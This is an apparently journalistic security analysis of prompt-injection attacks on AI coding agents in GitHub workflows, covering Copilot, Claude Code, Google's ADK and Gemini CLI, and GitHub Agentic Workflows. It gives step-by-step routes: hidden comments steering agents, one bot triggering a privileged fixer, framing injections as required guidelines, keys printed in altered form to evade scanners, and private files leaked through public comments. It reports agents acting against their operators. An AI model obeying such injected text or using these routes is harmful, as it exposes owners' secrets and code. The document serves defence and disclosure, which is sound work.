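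GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack. It filtered secrets out of the environment in which it ran commands, scanned its changes for keys before publishing them and restricted its network connections. Guan bypassed all three protections, but the attack still required someone on the project to assign the issue to Copilot. As in the Salesforce case, that person was entitled to start the agent but couldn't see the hostile text, which was in a comment that GitHub doesn't display on the page.

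Guan's results don't apply to every project that uses these agents. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs started by pull requests from forks, so the attack on Anthropic's reviewer works only if the workflow gives those jobs access to secrets.

Microsoft's study of the Claude Code action, published in June 2026, found that Claude's tool for reading files ran outside the sandbox used for its shell commands. Anthropic used this sandbox, an isolated environment from which it had removed the secrets, when outsiders could trigger the action. In a lab test, Microsoft's researchers got Claude to read a system file that contained the Anthropic key. Claude printed the key in an altered form that GitHub's scanner for leaked keys didn't recognize.

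| Product | Change after the report | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini CLI triage workflow | Google patched the workflow | Projects using the same pattern had to fix their own workflows |
| Claude Code Security Review | Anthropic blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation | The agent kept its other shell commands |
| Google's Gemini action | Google added warnings to the agent's instructions | The agent kept the same tools |
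| GitHub's Copilot agent | GitHub called the problem a known limitation of the design and said it was exploring tighter restrictions | The exposure of secrets to other processes on the runner |
| Claude Code action | Anthropic blocked the reading of certain system files in version 2.1.128, six days after Microsoft's report | A project can still admit every user |

The changes to the agents mostly blocked the route the researcher had demonstrated. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports Guan's view that the attack on Anthropic's reviewer still works in principle with different wording, although he didn't attempt a full bypass of the fix. He recommends allowing only the few tools an agent needs instead of banning dangerous ones as people discover them. Microsoft's finding supports him, because the company obtained the same kind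 of key a few weeks later by reading a file instead of running a command.

Anthropic told Guan that its reviewer "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That is a poor position for a tool that projects use on changes from the public, though it would be defensible if only trusted people's changes could reach the tool. Anthropic still rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid Guan $100 for it. Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500.

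Microsoft also reports real attempts, which the survey couldn't count. Its researchers began their study after seeing hostile instructions in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. In a copy of a large documentation project, someone posted a request to insert malicious code, disguised as a feature suggestion, and the agent prepared the change and submitted it for merging. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to test which instructions work before trying them elsewhere.

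Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, under which a workflow should never combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Cline's triage job combined all three. A triage agent has to read untrusted input and post its answers, so the practical choice is to remove its access to secrets. But the agent needs a key to call its model, so that key would have to stay in a separate process that the agent's tools can't read. GitHub has since adopted this approach in a restricted design for agent jobs.

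## Google's repository agents: a trusted bot as the trigger and over-broad cloud access

Cline let every user start an agent that could run commands. The team behind Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building AI agents, was more careful. In its public repository, some agents responded to anything strangers posted, while more powerful ones responded only to people the team trusted. But a stranger could get an agent that responded to everyone to start a restricted one. Lisichkin (2026), who works for Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, describes two ways of doing this in *I'll Just Call You*. He reported them to Google on 2 and 5 June and published them on 3 August. The Hacker News points out that the flaw was in the repository's automation, not in the ADK package that developers install.

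### How a stranger's issue started a maintainers' agent

The more serious route used two workflows that Google added the weekend after Lisichkin's first discovery. In the first, when an outsider opened or updated an issue, an agent read it and could post its analysis under the account name adk-bot. In the second, when someone posted a certain command as a comment, a coding agent wrote a fix for the issue and opened a pull request. Only an owner, member or collaborator of the project could start the fixing agent.

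An attack would go like this:

1. A stranger opens an issue containing text that steers the analysis agent.
2. The agent puts the command in its comment, which appears under adk-bot's name.
3. The fixing workflow looks up the account that posted the command and finds a collaborator.
4. The fixing agent starts and reads the issue, including the stranger's text.

The gate in step three worked as written. Unlike at ServiceNow, nobody had forged an identity, since adk-bot was a real collaborator and had posted the comment. The gate checked which account had posted the command, but the maintainers needed to know whether someone they trusted had decided to give it. A command from a person's account usually reflects that person's decision, unless the account has been stolen. An agent's account may post a command that nobody trusted decided to give, because whoever writes the agent's input can influence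 what it posts.

In terms of the intersection rule, the rights of the two possible requesters were roughly

- R(stranger) = {open an issue, get an analysis}
- R(adk-bot) = {open an issue, get an analysis, start the fixing agent}

and the gate looked up R(adk-bot).

This was possible because Google had given the agent an ordinary user account and a personal access token (PAT), a key that lets software act as a particular GitHub user. Comments made with a PAT can start new workflows. The agent could instead have commented with the token that GitHub generates for each job, which normally can't start new workflows because GitHub blocks this to prevent endless loops.

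### An agent that could only read, label and comment

Lisichkin's earlier route began with an agent that sorted pull requests and could only read, label and comment on them. It posted as adk-bot, a collaborator account, and a collaborator's comment addressed to Gemini CLI started a second workflow, in which Gemini took the rest of the comment as its instructions.

A list of an agent's own tools therefore understates what it can do. If P(a) is the set of actions agent a can take with its own tools, and its output can start agents b and c, then

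reach(a) = P(a) ∪ reach(b) ∪ reach(c).

For the sorting agent, P was {read, label, comment}, but its reach included everything Gemini could do. Google had connected Gemini to a limited set of GitHub functions, but a missing setting also let it run any shell command, which Google had not intended.

Lisichkin tested the handover in his own imitation of Google's project. The model ignored his text at first. It complied once he presented the handover as a step that the project's contribution guidelines required, because its instructions told it to apply those guidelines. Another researcher had already got Google's real agent to post a marker of his choosing, so that agent was also open to injection.

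An attacker could take a token from Gemini's job and use it to write to issues and pull requests. As RyotaK (2026) had already pointed out in *Poisoning Claude Code*, this access allows editing and deleting what others have written, as well as commenting. The attacker could rewrite a maintainer's comment to look like a request for an automated review, post an approval as GitHub's own bot and withdraw the request for a human reviewer. A second maintainer would then see a malicious pull request that a colleague and a bot appeared to have cleared.

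Google paid no reward for this report because a maintainer would still have had to merge the change, and Google doesn't reward attacks that depend on deceiving someone. That rule is reasonable for a reward programme but weaker as a security argument, because it relies on the maintainer's judgement, which the false review trail is designed to mislead.

Pillar calls its finding the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system, a claim that depends on a narrow definition. Two months before Pillar's publication, RyotaK had described a chain of two Claude workflows in which an attacker used the first to steal a token, then used the token to alter an issue the second would read. The ADK case is new in that the first agent itself gives the command that starts the second.

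### Declared permissions and the keys in the job

The fixing workflow's permissions block declares what the job may do on GitHub, but it governs only the token that GitHub generates, and the agent used adk-bot's PAT instead. A maintainer reviewing the workflow would probably have looked first at this block, which granted write access to issues, pull requests and the repository's contents. The workflow also stored the PAT under the name "GITHUB_TOKEN", which normally refers to the generated token.

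| Credential | What sets its limits | What is known about its access |
|---|---|---|
| Token generated by GitHub | The permissions block | Write access to issues, contents and pull requests, but the agent didn't use it |
| adk-bot's PAT | The token's own scopes and the bot's rights | Enough to comment and open pull requests, but its exact scopes are not public |
| Google API key | Settings at Google | Google has not disclosed its limits |
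| Google Cloud service-account key | The account's roles in Google Cloud | Access including Vertex AI, Google's platform for running AI models |

Tightening the permissions block would have changed only the first row. To establish W for this job, a reviewer would have had to find every credential the job held and look up each one's limits, most of which were set outside the workflow file. Lisichkin thinks the PAT was probably an older "classic" token, because the workflow operated on repositories with different owners, but he couldn't confirm this from public data.

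The fixing agent had one safeguard. Before it ran a command, a script rejected special characters that could chain commands together, then checked that the first word was "git" or "gh" (GitHub's command-line program). This was meant to limit the agent to ordinary work on code and issues, but it failed for several reasons.

Git can start other programs as part of its normal operation, so a command that begins with "git" may run other programs too. The script also didn't apply to the agent's tools for writing files. An agent that can write a program to disk and run it through a permitted command can in effect run anything, and the script doesn't check the program's contents. According to The Hacker News, the workflow had enabled every tool in the agent's software kit, including those for writing files.

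An attacker might not have needed to bypass the list of permitted programs. Both programs on it already had adk-bot's PAT, so an attacker could have steered the agent into changing things on GitHub with commands the script was meant to allow. Like a coarse OAuth scope, the list limited the kind of action but not the resource or the purpose.

### How far an attacker could have got

The evidence for this attack comes from a researchers' demonstration. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw or compromised an ADK release. Lisichkin's video shows the PAT being sent from a runner to a server he controlled, but Pillar had not told The Hacker News where the test ran or which credentials it reached by the time the article was published. Lisichkin also gave Google a log of other people's injection attempts in the repository.

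The possible damage is also uncertain, because nobody outside Google knows whether the PAT could have pushed code directly to the main branch. Google told Pillar that code went through a further internal import and review before reaching the codebase, and that the service account belonged to a project used only for managing GitHub. These are good reasons to doubt that a stranger could have got malware into ADK. But someone with the service-account key might still have used Vertex AI at Google's expense without changing any code.

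Google deleted the analysis and fixing workflows, along with a similar one for pull requests, in a patch dated 9 June 2026. In its note on the deletion, Google explained that the workflows processed untrusted content with broad repository credentials. On 2 July, Lisichkin confirmed that the workflows were gone but said that adk-bot's PAT was still broadly scoped. That is hard to reconcile with his statement that the token's scopes cannot be confirmed, although the token clearly still needed attention. Google confirmed on 21 July that it had fixed the issue.

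### Short-lived credentials for a broad role

The service-account key in the ADK job was a long-lived credential, and the usual advice is to replace such keys with short-lived credentials. Google's Gemini CLI repository had done this, but a stranger could still take over a cloud project. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, published on 18 August 2026, traces the problem to run-gemini-cli, Google's ready-made component for running Gemini CLI in GitHub jobs.

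The component can connect to Google Cloud through Workload Identity Federation, which lets a job prove its identity instead of storing a key:

1. GitHub signs a token stating which workflow is running and in which repository.
2. The job presents this token to Google Cloud and receives a short-lived access token in exchange.
3. The job uses the access token to act as a service account.

In an example in GitHub's documentation, the job also writes a credentials file that later steps use to log in to Google Cloud. The signed token proves that the right workflow is running, but a workflow that reads public issues passes this check no matter who opened the issue.

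According to Pillar Security, an attacker could use hidden instructions in a public issue to run commands on the job's machine, then read the credentials file and log in as the workflow's service account. That account had permission to impersonate other service accounts, and through them the attacker could get Editor access, which allows changes to most resources in a project.

Impersonation is a normal feature of Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for a service account* describes giving a calling account permission to create credentials for a second, more privileged account. The permission should cover only that second account. Spectral's *Ensure permissions to impersonate a service account are not granted* warns that granting this permission across a whole project effectively gives the caller the permissions of every service account in it. A service account with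 few permissions of its own can therefore still reach nearly everything. The formula for agents applies here too, with b and c as the accounts that a may impersonate.

The credential's short lifetime did little to prevent this. Expiry helps when a thief finds an old credential in a log or a backup, but this attacker would take a fresh one from a running job and could use it at once. If it expired too soon, he could open another issue to get a new one, and any changes he had already made to the project would remain. The account's role determined what he could do before the credential expired, and that role was far too broad.

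The danger extended beyond Google's own set-up. Pillar Security reports that the component's set-up script, which Google directed users to, created the permission that allowed the impersonation. Google's tutorial *Use Gemini CLI Security Extension for GitHub PR reviews* tells developers to copy and run this script. The tutorial recommends federation partly because a project then stores only variables, which are "inherently less sensitive" than secrets. The stored variables are less sensitive, but the job still has a working credential during a run.

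When Google launched the component in 2025, it promoted federation along with two other safeguards, according to TechTarget's *Google adds Gemini CLI for GitHub Actions coding agent*. Users could approve each shell command the agent might run and give the agent its own identity with restricted access. In the Gemini CLI repository, the list of approved commands was broken and the identity had too much access, so only federation was left to protect the project. Google later told Pillar that the project in the demonstration was a sandbox used only for Gemini CLI's triage automation. This reduces the harm to Google, but not to anyone who ran the same script in a project with valuable data.

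Pillar had found a flaw in the same repository a few months earlier. In May, Lisichkin (2026) reported in *My Agentic Trust Issues* that a public issue could lead to control of Gemini CLI's code. According to SecurityWeek, the triage agent ran in a mode that automatically approved every tool call.

### When any GitHub App counted as trusted

Anthropic's Claude Code action trusted bots in general, so a stranger could use their own bot instead of having to steer a particular one, as with Google's check. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found that the action's built-in check for write access made an exception for GitHub Apps, which are accounts for programs. The check let through any account whose name ended in "[bot]" without looking up its permissions.

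Anyone can create a GitHub App, and an app can open an issue in any public repository, even if nobody has installed it there. A stranger's app could therefore start Claude in workflows meant only for trusted users. The programmers presumably assumed that administrators had installed any app active in their repository. One of the action's two modes also checked that the account belonged to a human, but the mode for automated tasks did not.

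The repository containing the action's own code used a similar workflow. An attacker who took control of that repository could have altered the action for every project that depended on it.

RyotaK's report also has a clearer example of misleading declared permissions. The action's default workflow declared read access to code, issues and pull requests. It also let the job request a signed identity token, a permission that looks minor in the file. The action sent this token to Anthropic's server, which returned a token for the Claude app with write access to the code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. Someone reading the declaration would have concluded that the job couldn't change the code. As with run-gemini-cli, the job's proof of identity could be exchanged for much broader access than the job needed.

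RyotaK reported the exception for apps on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by extending the check for a human to the automated mode. He reported related misconfigurations the next day, which took several rounds of repairs between February and April. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 and paid him $4,800 in total. RyotaK notes that attackers had exploited variants of the misconfigurations, including at Cline, before he published his article in June.

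One of the repairs made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow started, to stop an attacker from changing the text once a trusted person had triggered the run. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* examines a later version of the action and finds that this protection could fail too. A maintainer authorized a run by applying a label, but a newer event of the same name from someone else could replace the maintainer's. According to CodeAnt AI, that person needed only GitHub's triage role, which allows commenting and labeling but not starting such a run directly.

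| Gate | What it tested | How someone without the right could pass |
|---|---|---|
| ADK's fixing workflow | Whether the posting account was an owner, member or collaborator | By getting adk-bot to post the command |
| Claude Code action before January 2026 | Whether the account could write to the repository or was a GitHub App | By creating a GitHub App |
| Claude Code action, version 1.0.185 | Whether the person behind the event could write to the repository | By having a newer event replace the one that was checked |

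### Approval that untrusted text cannot produce

Lisichkin recommends giving each agent its own identity, with narrow permissions and a record of what it does, instead of a user account with a long-lived PAT. If the analysis agent had used its own account, without collaborator status, the gate would have rejected its command. If it had used GitHub's generated token instead of the PAT, the permissions block would have described its real access, and its comments wouldn't normally have started another workflow.

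He also recommends that an agent be able to start a more privileged one only through a control that a prompt injection can't forge. A comment is a poor control because a language model can write one. A label is no better if the public agent can apply it, as ADK's sorting agent could. Requiring a maintainer to click an approval button is much safer, provided the agent has no credential that lets it give the approval itself. GitHub can hold a job until a listed reviewer approves it, which would suit a fixing agent that runs a few times a day.

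The approval also has to apply to a fixed piece of text, or someone can alter the issue afterwards, as RyotaK and CodeAnt AI showed. Even then, the maintainer may miss an instruction that GitHub doesn't display on the page, so narrow credentials are still needed alongside human approval.

Another option is to let the fixing agent start only if everyone behind the command has the right to start it:

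R(command) = R(adk-bot) ∩ R(stranger)

At Salesforce, a rule like this would have blocked comparisons that the employee was entitled to see. It would have caused little disruption at ADK, where no maintainer had asked for anything. But to apply the rule there, the second workflow would need the stranger's identity, which a comment from adk-bot doesn't include.

Lisichkin says ordinary precautions kept the flaws from compromising ADK. These included branch protection, which blocks unapproved changes to important code, and required human review. He wants agents to assist these controls, not replace them.

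Google now gives similar advice to developers. Saboo and Dong (2026) published *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* the day before Pillar's report on run-gemini-cli. In their example, a customer with a $149 order tells a support agent to refund $10,000. According to Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026), Google recommends giving each agent its own service account, which signs every change the agent makes to the database. A check outside the model enforces limits on transactions. The signature would reveal later tampering with a refund, but it identifies only the agent, much as adk-bot's name did. If the agent decided to pay the $10,000, its signature would be valid, and the transaction limit would have to stop the payment.

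By November, Google had also made it easier to avoid stored keys. Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026) reports that a managed vault for agents' credentials was generally available, and that a preview feature let agents prove their identity to other companies' services without long-lived API keys. Such tools could replace the service-account key in ADK's fixing job. Run-gemini-cli already worked without a stored key, so they wouldn't have helped there unless someone had also narrowed the service account's role.

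## GitHub Agentic Workflows: a restricted design and a leak across repositories

Google's fixing agent held a bot's token, so anyone who steered the agent could use or steal the token. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub released in February 2026, keeps credentials away from the agent. The agent can only propose changes on GitHub, and a separate job carries them out. In July, Noma Labs still got such an agent to publish a file from a private repository. The attack didn't need to break this separation, because the workflow allowed the agent to read the file and to reply in public.

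### From a Markdown file to a GitHub job

Maintainers write each workflow as a Markdown text file. The agent's instructions are in ordinary English, and settings at the top specify what starts the workflow, which tools the agent has and which changes it may propose. A compiler turns this file into a normal GitHub Actions file.

According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the compiler rejects invalid settings and pins each ready-made component to an exact version, so nobody can swap in a different version later. In strict mode, which is the default, it also refuses to give the agent write permissions and requires explicit network settings.

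GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that GitHub assumes an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use. GitHub therefore tries to limit what a manipulated agent can do, instead of relying on the model to resist manipulation.

### One issue and the credentials at each stage

Suppose a stranger opens an issue reporting that a company's public app crashes when exporting a file, and the company has a workflow that answers new issues with a comment. The issue passes through five stages.

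| Stage | What happens | Credentials present |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation job | Code checks whether the run may start | The token GitHub issues to each job |
| Activation job | Code cleans up the issue's text | The token GitHub issues to each job |
| Agent job | The agent reads the issue, looks at the code and drafts a comment | None in the agent's container, but neighbouring containers hold the model key and a GitHub token |
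| Detection job | A second agent examines the draft | Access to a model, but no permission to write to GitHub |
| Comment job | Code posts the comment | A token that can write to issues |

The clean-up in the activation job counters several known tricks. It makes hidden HTML comments visible, replaces links to unapproved sites with "(redacted)" and stops mentions of people from notifying them. A hostile request in plain English still passes through unchanged, so the label "Safe for AI consumption" in GitHub's diagram overstates the protection.

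The agent then runs in a container, an isolated environment on the runner. It reaches its model through a proxy that adds the key, and GitHub through a gateway that connects it to a set of read-only tools. A firewall blocks any internet address the maintainers haven't allowed. These measures address the theft of runner secrets.

The agent can still use those credentials. GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't check which program inside the agent's container is calling it. Likewise, the gateway uses the stored token to fetch a file whether the maintainers' instructions or a stranger's issue prompted the request. Moving the credential to another container prevents theft, but a stranger could still trick the agent into misusing it, which would make the agent a confused deputy.

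When the agent finishes, its draft comment is only a stored file. Ordinary code then checks whether the maintainers allow this kind of change and whether the agent has proposed too many, for example more than three pull requests in one run. It also filters the content for unwanted links and secrets. It matches secrets by their exact values, so it could miss a key printed in altered form, as in Microsoft's lab test of the Claude Code action.

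The detection agent uses the same AI engine as the workflow, with instructions to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. If it reports a threat, the workflow normally stops before publishing anything, but maintainers can choose a warning instead. GitHub's *feat* (2026), the public record of a change to the product, includes a run in which the detection engine produced no result. The workflow still opened a pull request, with a warning that a person had to review it.

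Only the final job can post the comment. It contains no model, so the stranger's words can end up in the comment but can't make the job do anything else.

### Whose content the agent may read

GitHub can also filter what the agent reads according to who wrote it, a feature it calls integrity filtering. Maintainers can choose from four levels, each of which also admits content from the levels above it.

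| Minimum level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch |
| `approved` | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| `unapproved` | Content from contributors and first-time contributors |
| `none` | Content from everyone else, except blocked users |

Public repositories get `approved` by default. For triage, GitHub recommends `unapproved`, but even that excludes people with no previous connection to the project, who may be the ones reporting bugs. An agent meant to read every stranger's report needs `none`, and GitHub advises against applying such a workflow's output without review.

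The filter applies to content the agent fetches through GitHub's tools. The text of the issue that started the run can reach the agent separately, from the activation job. Maintainers who want to exclude strangers should therefore also prevent strangers' issues from starting the workflow.

Integrity filtering is meant to block untrusted instructions, and it does little to stop private information from leaking. It treats everything in a private repository as at least `approved`, so a confidential file passes the default filter.

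### What Noma's agent published

Levi, in *GitLost*, published on 6 July 2026, describes a workflow with four relevant settings:

1. It started when an issue was assigned to someone.
2. The agent read the issue's title and body.
3. The agent could post a comment in reply.
4. The agent could read other repositories in the organization, including private ones.

The researchers opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a colleague. It asked for the contents of README files, which describe a project, from several repositories. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent fetched one README from a public repository and one from a private one, then posted both in a public comment. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the issue also targeted a third repository, which had no README.

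GitHub had guardrails against this kind of disclosure, but they did not stop it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the failed guardrails as belonging to Copilot, the model-based agent in the test, so it is unclear whether the detection job ever examined the comment. Noma used its own repositories, so the test exposed no real company's code. The test shows that this kind of leak is possible, but not how many organizations have a workflow like this one.

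Assigning an issue triggered the workflow. People on the project normally decide which issues to assign, but here an automation assigned every issue that arrived. A check on the account that assigned the issue would have approved the automation, much as Google's gate approved adk-bot.

Levi classifies GitLost as prompt injection, and the agent acted against its operator's intent. But the request was close to an ordinary question about a document. If the maintainers had told the agent to answer questions from anywhere in the company's code, responding to the same issue would have been part of its task, and the case would have resembled the workflow identity hijacking that Levi described two months later.

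### Why limits on writing did not protect secrets

GitHub's checks on writing cover whether the agent may post a comment, how many it may post, and whether the text contains anything forbidden. Noma's workflow had permission to comment, and one comment was enough to leak the data. A README needn't contain a key or a suspicious link, so the filters had nothing definite to detect. The firewall didn't stop the leak either, because the data left through GitHub itself.

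GitHub had recognized part of this danger in its March post, which warned that a manipulated agent could hide stolen credentials in public issues, pull requests or comments. GitHub's main defence is to keep credentials out of the agent's reach, but a company can't do the same with private code that it wants the agent to read.

GitHub's home page for the product has the same gap. GitHub promises six layers that "prevent agents from leaking private data", and defines private data in the page's diagram as "secrets and credentials". That definition excludes the README, although its owner had put it in a private repository.

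The intersection rule identifies what went wrong in Noma's test:

- R(stranger) = {read public repositories, get a public reply}
- W = {read public repositories, read private repositories, post a public reply}

The stranger was entitled to a reply, but the agent's earlier read of the private repository was outside R, so limits on the reply came too late. In *GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos*, Levi attributes the leak to a mismatch between where the agent has permissions and where its inputs come from.

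Checking the requester's rights would have blocked Noma's outsider, but a similar leak could occur with an honest employee. Suppose she comments on the public issue and asks the agent why the export fails. She and the agent are both allowed to read the private server code, and finding the cause is part of the task. The agent then explains the fault in public, perhaps quoting the code. No one has exceeded their permissions, but the company has published private information, so the system also needs to check who can read the answer.

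### GitHub's response and a later protection

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing, and SiliconANGLE reports that GitHub knew publication was coming. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* says GitHub did not respond to The Register's questions. Noma had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it when The Next Web's article appeared.

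Code can prevent this particular leak without recognizing an injection, because it can check whether an agent is about to send private content to a public place. The Next Web also reports that the flaw has no code fix, which is reasonable if "the flaw" means prompt injection in general. Levi explains in SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows* that natural language has no clean boundary between data and instructions, so defenders have to rely on isolation, review and limited credentials.

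GitHub's gateway now has controls of this kind. On 12 July, six days after Noma's post, GitHub merged a change that lets maintainers opt out of two protections against private content reaching public places. One is called `forcePublicRepos`, which suggests that it restricts the agent to public repositories. The other depends on whether the destination is public. Maintainers can exempt particular tool servers from the second protection or switch off both protections entirely, but in strict mode the compiler rejects switching off both.

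If the protections work as described, Noma's workflow should now fail unless its maintainers have deliberately allowed the flow. It isn't clear that GitLost prompted the protections. GitHub's record of the change doesn't mention Noma, and the gateway's specification already defined them. GitHub had also promised controls based on whether repositories were public or private in its March post.

### A product flaw or a customer's mistake

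Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Expert Insights focuses more on the workflow, which it describes as misconfigured and over-permissioned, but also notes that the guardrail failed.

The documentation partly supports the second view. According to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agent cannot read other repositories by default. Someone has to create a personal access token that covers them and add it to the workflow. GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* also requires explicit authentication for other repositories and recommends GitHub Apps over personal tokens. An organization that never gave its agents this access was not exposed to the leak Noma demonstrated.

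But GitHub made it easy to give too much access. The `allowed-repos` setting limits which repositories a workflow can access, but by default it allows every repository that a broad token can reach. One of GitHub's sample configurations still allows every repository in the organization. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, includes an example that allows only one repository.

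The two pages also explain the setting differently. According to GitHub Next, it limits which repositories the agent can access, while according to GitHub's reference page, it defines where the filtering policy applies. It is therefore safer for a maintainer to narrow the token itself, because that limits the agent however the gateway applies the setting.

The danger was already known. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* had described an attack in May 2025 in which Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used an issue in a public repository to make an agent reveal private information through GitHub's official tool server. GitHub built Agentic Workflows knowing that agents might misuse legitimate channels, and public comments are an obvious example.

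The customer and GitHub therefore share responsibility. The customer gave access to private repositories to an agent that answered strangers. GitHub accepted that combination and let private text go into a public comment, even though its platform records which repositories are public. A maintainer might add the token to help the agent understand the company's software without realizing that a comment could expose private code. As with GitHub's restriction on the shared cache, a default that keeps private text out of public comments protects more people than a warning in the documentation.

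### Breaking the path with one change

Any one of three changes would have stopped the leak in Noma's test.

| Change | Why the leak stops | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads only the public repository | It has no private text to publish | It can't use internal code or notes to diagnose a bug |
| The agent makes no public reply | Any private text stays inside the organization | The person who reported the bug waits for a human answer |
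| Only trusted authors' text reaches the agent | The stranger's request never reaches the model | Maintainers must handle or approve strangers' reports first |

Limiting the agent to reading one repository is the simplest change. It affects ordinary triage the least, because an agent can label an issue, find a duplicate or ask for a version number without seeing private code. The restriction also works when an employee asks the question. It affects a company more if its public app depends on private server code, because the agent may see the symptom of a bug but not its cause.

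If maintainers remove the public reply, the agent can keep its broad read access to the code, but they have to close every other public output too. New issues and pull requests can carry text just as comments can. Even labels can carry a little information, since an agent that may apply any combination of ten labels can signal 2¹⁰ = 1,024 messages. GitHub offers a staged mode that previews outputs without writing anything, so a maintainer could read the draft and post it by hand. The maintainer would probably notice a private README in an answer to a stranger.

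A public triage agent loses most of its usefulness if it is limited to trusted authors. Maintainers can approve a stranger's issue with a label, but they have to read it first. The trust check also has to cover the issue's author as well as the account that triggered the run. GitHub's *Example* describes a setting that can skip runs based on the author's standing in the project.

GitHub's optional approval by reaction is riskier. When maintainers turn it on, a thumbs-up or heart from a trusted person raises an issue to `approved` by default. People often use a thumbs-up to show that they have the same bug or like a suggestion, so a maintainer could accidentally let a stranger's text reach the agent. A trusted-author rule also doesn't help when an employee asks a good-faith question in public.

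A company that needs both public answers and broad access can divide the work between two agents. One reads only the public repository and replies to strangers. The other can search private code but reports its findings privately to a maintainer, who decides what to tell the person who reported the bug. A hostile issue might still mislead the second agent, but the agent could not publish what it found in a public comment.

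## Delegation tokens: carrying the requester's identity to every action

GitHub's gateway used the same token for every request, no matter who had prompted it. A delegation token would have let the gateway check who was behind each request. This short-lived token identifies both the requester and the agent acting for them, and limits what the agent may do. The workflow gets a new one for each request, so it no longer needs a standing credential that works for everyone.

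### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth already has a procedure for obtaining such tokens, defined by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, approved this standard for services in general. In a typical case, a service receives a user's request and has to call a second service on her behalf, and an AI agent is in the same position.

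Suppose an accounts clerk at the supplier asks the billing agent for Alder's July invoice:

1. The clerk signs in, and the company's login system issues a signed token that identifies her. This is the subject token. It can include a field called `may_act`, which names who may act for her, in this case the billing agent.
2. The agent's software has a signed token of its own, the actor token.
3. The software sends both tokens to the company's authorization server, the program that issues access tokens, and proves its own identity. It names the service it wants to call, known as the audience, and the scope it needs.
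4. The server verifies both tokens, checks whether the agent may act for the clerk and applies the company's policy.
5. The server returns a new token with the clerk as its subject and the agent in a field called `act`, short for actor. The token works only at the invoice service, permits only reading and expires after five minutes.
6. The software presents the new token to the invoice service.

RFC 8693 lets a company skip the proof of identity in step three, but Jones and colleagues warn that anyone who stole the clerk's token could then exchange it for others. They also explain that a request that names several scopes and several services covers every scope at every service. Three scopes and four services make 12 combinations, so software should request a separate token for each service.

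The standard allows the new token to be narrower than the old one but doesn't require it. In its example of delegation, the scope stays the same, and the server issues the new token, which lasts an hour, 50 seconds before the subject token expires. Cancelling the first token doesn't automatically cancel the second, so if the supplier dismissed the clerk at noon, the agent might still be able to act for her afterwards. If the new token lasted only five minutes, that ability would end by 12:05.

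### What an anonymous email earns

The table compares the decoded fields of the clerk's token with those of the token the supplier's software should use for an anonymous email. Both requests arrive at 10:00.

| Field | Meaning | Clerk's request | Anonymous email |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Who issued the token | The supplier's authorization server | The supplier's authorization server |
| `sub` | On whose behalf the action takes place | The accounts clerk | The public support agent |
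| `act` | Who is acting for that person | The billing agent | Absent |
| `aud` | Where the token works | The invoice service | The price list |
| `scope` | What it permits | Read invoices | Read prices |
| `exp` | When it expires | 10:05 | 10:05 |

A token exchange requires a subject token, which an anonymous email doesn't provide, so no exchange takes place in the last column. The agent logs in as itself, under an account that can see only public information. The stranger can still get an answer about prices, but if he asks for Alder's invoice, the invoice service rejects the agent's token because it is meant for a different service. The reply can include a link to a customer portal, where Alder's real accountant could sign in and obtain a subject token.

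This works only if the agent's own account has few rights. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an "autonomous flow" for tasks started by an event or a schedule, in which the token normally has the agent as its subject and no `act` field. An incoming email is also an event, so if a builder used this flow for the billing mailbox and gave the agent broad rights, a stranger's email could again make the agent act with those rights.

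Another mistake would be to name a requester whose identity hasn't been verified. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a format for passing identity between the services inside a company. When a service has no incoming token, the draft lets that service name the subject, either in a token it signs itself or even in unsigned data. The server that issues transaction tokens must check whether the service may do this, but the draft leaves the policy to each company. If the billing workflow named the address in an email's "From" line as the subject, it would turn an unverified claim into a signed statement that later services would trust.

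### Impersonation, delegation and chains of agents

RFC 8693 covers two ways for one party to act for another. With impersonation, the token names only the clerk, so the invoice service cannot tell the agent from her. With delegation, the token names both the clerk and the agent. Software that submits only a subject token can get only an impersonation token. If it also submits an actor token, the authorization server decides whether to name the agent in the token it issues.

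Delegation suits agents better because the invoice service can check the agent's rights as well as the clerk's, and an investigator can later tell what the clerk did from what the agent did for her. Impersonation is still useful for services that don't understand the `act` field. A company can limit an impersonation token's scope and lifetime or make it single-use, but the agent's mistakes will still appear in the service's log as the clerk's.

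When one agent hands work to another, the `act` fields can nest. The outermost one names the agent acting now, and the earlier agents appear inside it. If Google's ADK repository had used such tokens, the fixing agent's token could have read:

- `sub`: the stranger who opened the issue
- `act`: the fixing agent
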